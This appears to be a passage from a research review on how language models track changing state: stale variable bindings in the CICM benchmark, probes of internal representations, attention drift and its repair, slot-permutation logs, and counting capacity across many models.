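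Ootani (2026), in *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers*, shows that both kinds of failure can occur on one task. Models with 6,000 to 10,000 parameters were shown two objects and had to give the shape of the one on the right, a question that Ootani had excluded from training. When the models received the scene as text, a probe did no better than on a control task with arbitrary labels, so the answer was missing at the final position. When they received it as a structured vector, probes recovered the right shape 95% of the time, but the models answered correctly only about 20% of the time. Changing the left-hand object's shape altered their answers, while changing the right-hand object's shape had no effect beyond chance. The models received this vector at every position, so the probe may have recovered the shape partly from the input itself. These failures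 also came from missing training, not from length.

The probe's training also limits what it can show about the order of failure. At 512 tokens, Qwen answered none of the probing trials correctly, so the probe was trained only on failures and may have learned to correct for the pull of the competing value in that particular kind of prompt. Its 39% accuracy shows that the final vector still contains some information about the right value, but not that a readout that also has to work on short prompts could extract it.

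Ravulapalli and colleagues measured the main probe results at one filler length, and Karim and colleagues at two. At 128 tokens, Qwen's answers were almost always right, so its final vector must have contained the value. At 256 tokens, most of its answers were wrong, but the right value was still readable in most cases where it chose a wrong candidate. At 512 tokens, the answers had failed completely, and the value was readable in 39% of such cases. In this model, with this filler, the answers fail earlier than a refitted probe does, though the readable signal also declines. Measurements between 128 and 256 tokens are needed to show whether the signal starts to weaken before the answers do.

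## Variables reassigned many times: old values returned in place of current ones

When a text assigns a variable several times, a model can return an earlier value instead of the current one. *When Context Changes* calls this error stale binding and introduces a benchmark for it, Controlled In-Context Memory (CICM). CICM sorts wrong answers into old values of the right variable, values of other variables, and everything else.

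### Old values do more harm than length

The simplest test is a list of assignments that repeatedly change one variable, with unrelated lines added to bring the text to a fixed length. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly perfect when the variable was never reassigned. The table shows its accuracy when the list contained two or eight old values.

| Old values | 20 lines | 40 lines | 80 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
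| 2 | 91% | 85% | 70% |
| 8 | 51% | 45% | 38% |

Extra lines lowered accuracy only when the variable had old values. Across 900 prompts with two, four or eight old values, the model made 333 errors, and in 331 of them it returned an old value of the right variable. It tended to return recent ones. With eight old values, 44% of these errors were the most recent old value, compared with the 12.5% expected if the model chose evenly among them.

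Larger models tolerate more reassignments. With 64 old values in 320 lines, GPT-4o gave 7 wrong answers out of 50, all of them old values. With 256 old values in a long dialogue, it returned an old value on 32 of 36 prompts, even when it could write a sentence of reasoning first. GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all 36 correctly, and DeepSeek V4 Pro answered 34. Those three models reasoned at length before answering, so their scores don't show what they could do in a single pass.

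Finding a variable's last assignment is computationally much easier than composing shuffles. A line holds the answer if it assigns the variable and no later line does, and a constant-depth circuit can check this for all lines at once. The earlier theorem about softmax attention with a fixed number of bits shows that no such model can track reassigned variables at every length, but it can't explain errors in a list of 20 lines.

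### Following a parcel through 2,048 operations

In a harder CICM task, a warehouse or software-release log describes 16 slots, each holding one item. Each operation rotates the contents of two, three or four slots, and only committed operations in the "production" branch count. After 2,048 operations, the model must identify the item in one slot. As a control, the researchers gave the model the final contents of all the slots and asked the same question.

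| Model | Full log | Final contents supplied |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

Opus gave 18 correct answers out of 40, while guessing among the 16 items would give two or three. Nine of its 22 failures were responses that reached the limit of 128,000 output tokens, and the other 13 were completed but wrong.

Rotating items among slots is permutation composition expressed in words, and 16 slots are enough to include the hard case of five objects. But both models wrote out their reasoning, which removes the limit imposed by a fixed number of layers. Opus worked backward from the slot in the question. In one log where it failed, its written trace was correct for 210 moves and then followed the wrong slot. At that rate, a full log would contain about 280 relevant moves. If slips were independent, about one per 500 such moves would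 be enough to produce Opus's 58% success rate on completed answers.

Sol had failed on all four pilot logs. It answered all four correctly when the researchers cancelled every operation that didn't affect the item in question and left the chain of relevant moves unchanged. It also succeeded when they inserted the correct slot contents before the last 512 operations. These checks are small, but they suggest that the length of the log was not the main problem and that Sol had trouble picking out the relevant moves among many similar ones, as Jev did with its project records.

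CICM counts all of Opus's completed wrong answers as old values because each named an earlier occupant of the slot. This label means little here because nearly every item passes through every slot over hundreds of moves, so almost any wrong item would qualify.

On StateBench, the newer models Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 also handled plain assignments but failed on long texts with swaps. GPT-6 Astra gave the right current value in all 50 CICM dialogues that the researchers used to check their labels, though these had at most four old values. Models can still track long series of swaps by writing out their reasoning, as some did on the room-swap documents.

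### Reading the current value behind an old answer

To test the models' internal states, the researchers used 1,200 dialogues in which a user changes preferences about music, meals and learning styles. In each dialogue, the preference being tested has between one and six old values. A linear probe read the last layer at the position where the answer begins and assigned a probability to each of 21 possible values. When the model answered with an old value, the probe gave the current value an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2% in Llama-3.1-8B. Adjusted for prompt length, these averages were about 7 percentage points lower than those for correct answers.

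Probes trained on shuffled labels gave the right value only 3.2% to 6.4% of the time, but this baseline is too easy to beat. Guessing among the values the dialogue had assigned to the right variable would succeed about 29% of the time, or about 45% if the guess also excluded the model's wrong answer. Both estimates assume that errors were spread evenly across the different numbers of old values. The probes did far better than either, so they distinguished the current value from older values of the same variable.

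The probes may have relied partly on the layout of the dialogues. In half of the dialogues, the user later says "I am still thinking about" the most recent old value. A probe can learn that the value in this reminder is never the right one. A reader could also take the reminder to mean that the user has gone back to the old value. Of Qwen's 589 old-value answers, 507 came from dialogues with the reminder. When the researchers reworded it to say that the value was an earlier choice and no longer current, the share of old-value answers in these dialogues fell from 84.8% to 25.5%. Many of the original errors may therefore have come from this reading of the reminder rather than from a failure to select the current value.

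Ambiguous wording doesn't explain all of the old-value answers. In a separate test, every dialogue stated clearly that the repeated value was obsolete, and only the position of that statement changed. Moving the statement close to the question raised Qwen's rate of old-value answers from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o gave no old-value answers with the statement in either position.

### Attention drift

In each attention head, the final position has a query vector and every token up to that point has a key vector. How well the query matches each key determines how much attention that token receives. To compare old and current assignments, the researchers computed

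$$\rho_{\text{old}} = \frac{A_{\text{old}}}{A_{\text{old}} + A_{\text{current}}},$$

where $A$ is the total attention on each group of assignments. They call a shift toward the old ones attention drift. In Qwen, $\rho_{\text{old}}$ was 19.4 percentage points higher on old-value errors than on correct answers. In Llama, the difference was 1.2 points, which was indistinguishable from zero.

The comparison adjusts for prompt length but not for the reminder, which was present in 86% of Qwen's old-value answers and only 16% of its correct ones. Some of the 19.4 points may therefore reflect differences between the dialogues rather than the cause of the errors. A better-matched comparison paired dialogues of equal length, one with a conflicting update and one without. The update drew attention toward the old value in all five models with reliable controls, even when they answered correctly.

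Replacing parts of the computation gives stronger evidence. The researchers took 120 lists on which Qwen had failed and renamed the variable in the earlier assignments, keeping all the values and positions. Qwen answered these new versions correctly. They then copied one component at a time from the successful run into the failed one and measured how far this restored the gap $g$ between the scores of the current and old values:

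$$R = 100 \times \frac{g_{\text{replaced}} - g_{\text{failed}}}{g_{\text{successful}} - g_{\text{failed}}}$$

| Component copied from the successful run | Gap restored |
|---|---|
| Hidden states, early and middle layers | −0.5% |
| Hidden states, late layers | 78.1% |
| Keys of the old assignments | 49.2% |
| Key of the current assignment | −21.3% |
| Query at the final position | 11.2% |

The large effect of the late hidden states is weak evidence of where the error began, because these states may already contain the answer. The result for the keys is more specific, since the old assignments' keys matched the question too well and changing them removed about half of the error.

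In Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, the researchers traced these errors to individual attention heads. One head put 57% of its attention on the current value when the model was about to answer correctly and 8% when it was about to return an old value. The information the head would pass on from the current value hardly differed between the two cases. Removing the heads that favored old values corrected 38% of errors on new examples, while removing random sets of heads corrected 9%.

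### How several old values can outweigh one current value

*When Context Changes* explains the competition with a one-layer model that copies whatever it attends to. If assignment $i$ has attention score $s_i$, the model returns its value with probability

$$P(v_i) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

Suppose the current value's score is 1 higher than that of each old value. With one old value, the current one has a probability of $e/(e+1)$, or 73%. With three, its probability falls to 48%, less than the old values' combined probability, and with eight it falls to 25%, even though its score stays the same.

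A later position doesn't guarantee a higher score either. Many models mark position by rotating the query and key vectors, which makes the score rise and fall with distance. In the paper's example, which uses a single rotation with a period of 10 tokens, a current value 1 token away outweighs an old value 5 tokens away by six to one. If both values are 5 tokens further back, the ratio reverses.

The accumulation argument doesn't fully explain the errors, because the tested models always gave their top-scoring answer. With three old values, the current value still ranks first at 48%, ahead of 17% for each old one, so the model would return it. Extra old values can still make errors more likely if their scores vary, because there are more chances for one of them to score highest. For example, if each of eight old values independently had a 10% chance of outscoring the current one, at least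 one would do so 57% of the time.

### Shifting attention back

The researchers then tried to correct the answers by adding a bias $\beta$ to the attention scores of the current value and subtracting it from those of the old values, in selected heads at the final position. This multiplies the ratio of current to old attention by $e^{2\beta}$. In the example with three old values, $\beta = 1$ would raise the current value's share from 48% to 87%. The bias adapted to each input for the first four models in the table and was fixed for the last two. For comparison, the last column shows accuracy when the researchers restated the current value before the question.

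| Model | Original accuracy | With shifted attention | With a reminder of the current value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16% | 95% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | 89% | 65% |
| Mistral-7B | 5% | 81% | 98% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47% | 92% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38% | 69% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 41% | 42% | 99% |

In all six models, at least 98% of the originally correct answers stayed correct. Shifting attention at random positions had almost no effect. However, the method relied on a program that parsed the dialogue to find the current value and its position. The repair shows that attention can control the answer and that the value is still intact at the position where it was stated, but not that the vector at the final position contained the value before the repair.

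### Whether an overwritten value stays readable

Ravulapalli and colleagues found much weaker evidence of a surviving value. In Pythia-1.4B, their probe identified the right value on 64% of wrong answers when each binding was set once, but on only 31% when a later instruction overwrote it. They describe 31% as near the chance of picking the right listed value at random. That chance is 25% with the four bindings in their replication, but 12.5% with the eight in their main test. The probe's score alone also doesn't show how often it read the old value instead.

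The results for Pythia-160M in *When Context Changes* are closer to this finding than to the results for Qwen and Llama. The researchers cut dialogues off at successive points and asked the question at each one. In 39 of 121 dialogues that ended in an old-value answer, the model already favored the old value right after the update. In the other 82, it did so only after later text. Over the same stretch, the average probability the probe assigned to the current value fell from 81% to 35%, compared with at most about 22% for shuffled labels. This probability and the model's accuracy declined together, but the researchers had selected these dialogues for their wrong final answers, so the comparison doesn't show which declined first.

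The researchers changed only the current assignment, replacing its key with one from a successful run. This fixed 93% of failures when the question followed immediately, but only 9% when the question came after the remaining dialogue, which repeated the old value.

None of these probes was tested on pairs of texts with the same values in the same places but different updates. Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, built such pairs from dialogues in which a model searches a database for a user, for example to find a hotel. Both texts in a pair mention the same two values, and only a closing cue determines which one is current, so a probe that detects only which values are present, or where they are, would score 50%. Across eight models, a linear probe applied just before the model wrote its query scored between 51% and 59%. Nonlinear probes did no better.

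| Source | Model | Position of the probe | Current value read | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When Context Changes* | Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | after the question names the variable | 85%, 82% (mean probability, old-value errors) | 3–6%, shuffled labels |
| *When Context Changes* | Pythia-160M | after the question names the variable | 35% (mean probability, old-value errors) | about 22%, shuffled labels |
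| Ravulapalli and colleagues | Pythia-1.4B | after the question names the variable | 31% (accuracy, wrong answers) | 12.5% or 25% |
| Dokme and Heck | eight models | before the model names a variable | 51–59% (accuracy, all pairs) | 50% |

The probe's position probably explains much of the low score in the last row, because the model may not look up a value until it has named the variable in its query. On ordinary dialogues, Dokme and Heck's probe identified the value only 18% to 31% of the time from this position, but 62% to 94% of the time at the variable's name, once they supplied it. Llama-70B also chose the current value in both texts of 72% of the pairs, even though the probe scored near chance, so a model can resolve an update that a probe can't read in advance. Repeating the paired test after the variable's name, on trials the model gets wrong, would be more informative.

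The old value continues to affect the answer even when the model resolves the update. Dokme and Heck blocked attention to a value's only mention in 214 pairs per model. This lowered the value's log-probability relative to the other value by an average of 14.7 when it was current, and still by 6.3 when the closing cue had replaced it. In conversations where a model had searched with an outdated value, blocking attention to that value's mention corrected 61% of the errors in Qwen-7B and 39% in Llama-8B, while blocking other mentions corrected 7% to 11%. These errors arose without any planted reminder, so they support the competition account better than many of the CICM dialogues do.

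### Counting identical items

Counting repeated items tests state tracking without giving the model old values to copy. Dai and Fan gave 205 models strings such as "a, a, a" and asked how many items there were, increasing the length one item at a time. They define a model's counting capacity as the length at which it stops giving the exact answer most of the time. To find this length, they fit a cut-off with one success rate above 50% before it and another below 50% after it.

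The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 96, Claude Opus 5 reached 179 and Claude Fable 5 reached 317. Accuracy typically fell from above 80% to below 20% over a range about a tenth of the capacity. For the median of the 77 models tested with and without reasoning, turning it on made no difference. But on a task where four objects swap places, reasoning raised the length models could handle by a median factor of 4.6. Dai and Fan suggest that a written tally doesn't help much with identical items because nothing links each number to the item the model had reached when it wrote that number.

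Constant-depth circuits can count, so the circuit limit doesn't explain these failures. Difficulty maintaining a state isn't the only cause either. Two models that Dai and Fan asked to copy the sequence also failed after a few hundred items, and one model counted to 89 with commas between the items but only to 19 with section signs. Without reasoning, counting capacity correlated with the object-swapping results across 22 models (0.66), but excluding the five Anthropic models lowered the correlation to 0.31.

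Six open-weight models showed signs of keeping a running count. When Dai and Fan replaced the activations at the last eight to twelve items with those from a sequence of a different length, the models sometimes continued from the other sequence's count. The final answer exactly matched the expected total in 10 of 13 cases for gpt-oss-20b, but less often for Gemma-4-26B (9 of 20) and gpt-oss-120b (7 of 18).

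Just past each model's capacity, the readings from a linear probe in an early layer still rose with sequence length, though less steeply than they had within capacity. In the last layer, the readings fell as the true count rose. No probe gave the exact count, but Dai and Fan had fitted these probes on lengths the models could handle, so new probes might still have recovered it. *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, an earlier version with 126 models and a looser threshold, had reported that the linear signal in Gemma 3 27B disappeared when the answers failed.

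In *Count Me If You Can*, Bai and Mehrotra found that a linear probe could recover the count from two models of about 30 billion parameters even when the models answered incorrectly. The average activations for neighboring counts were three to six times closer together for high counts than for low ones. At high counts, a modest error in the activations could therefore turn a correct count into a neighboring one, while a probe could still read the approximate count.
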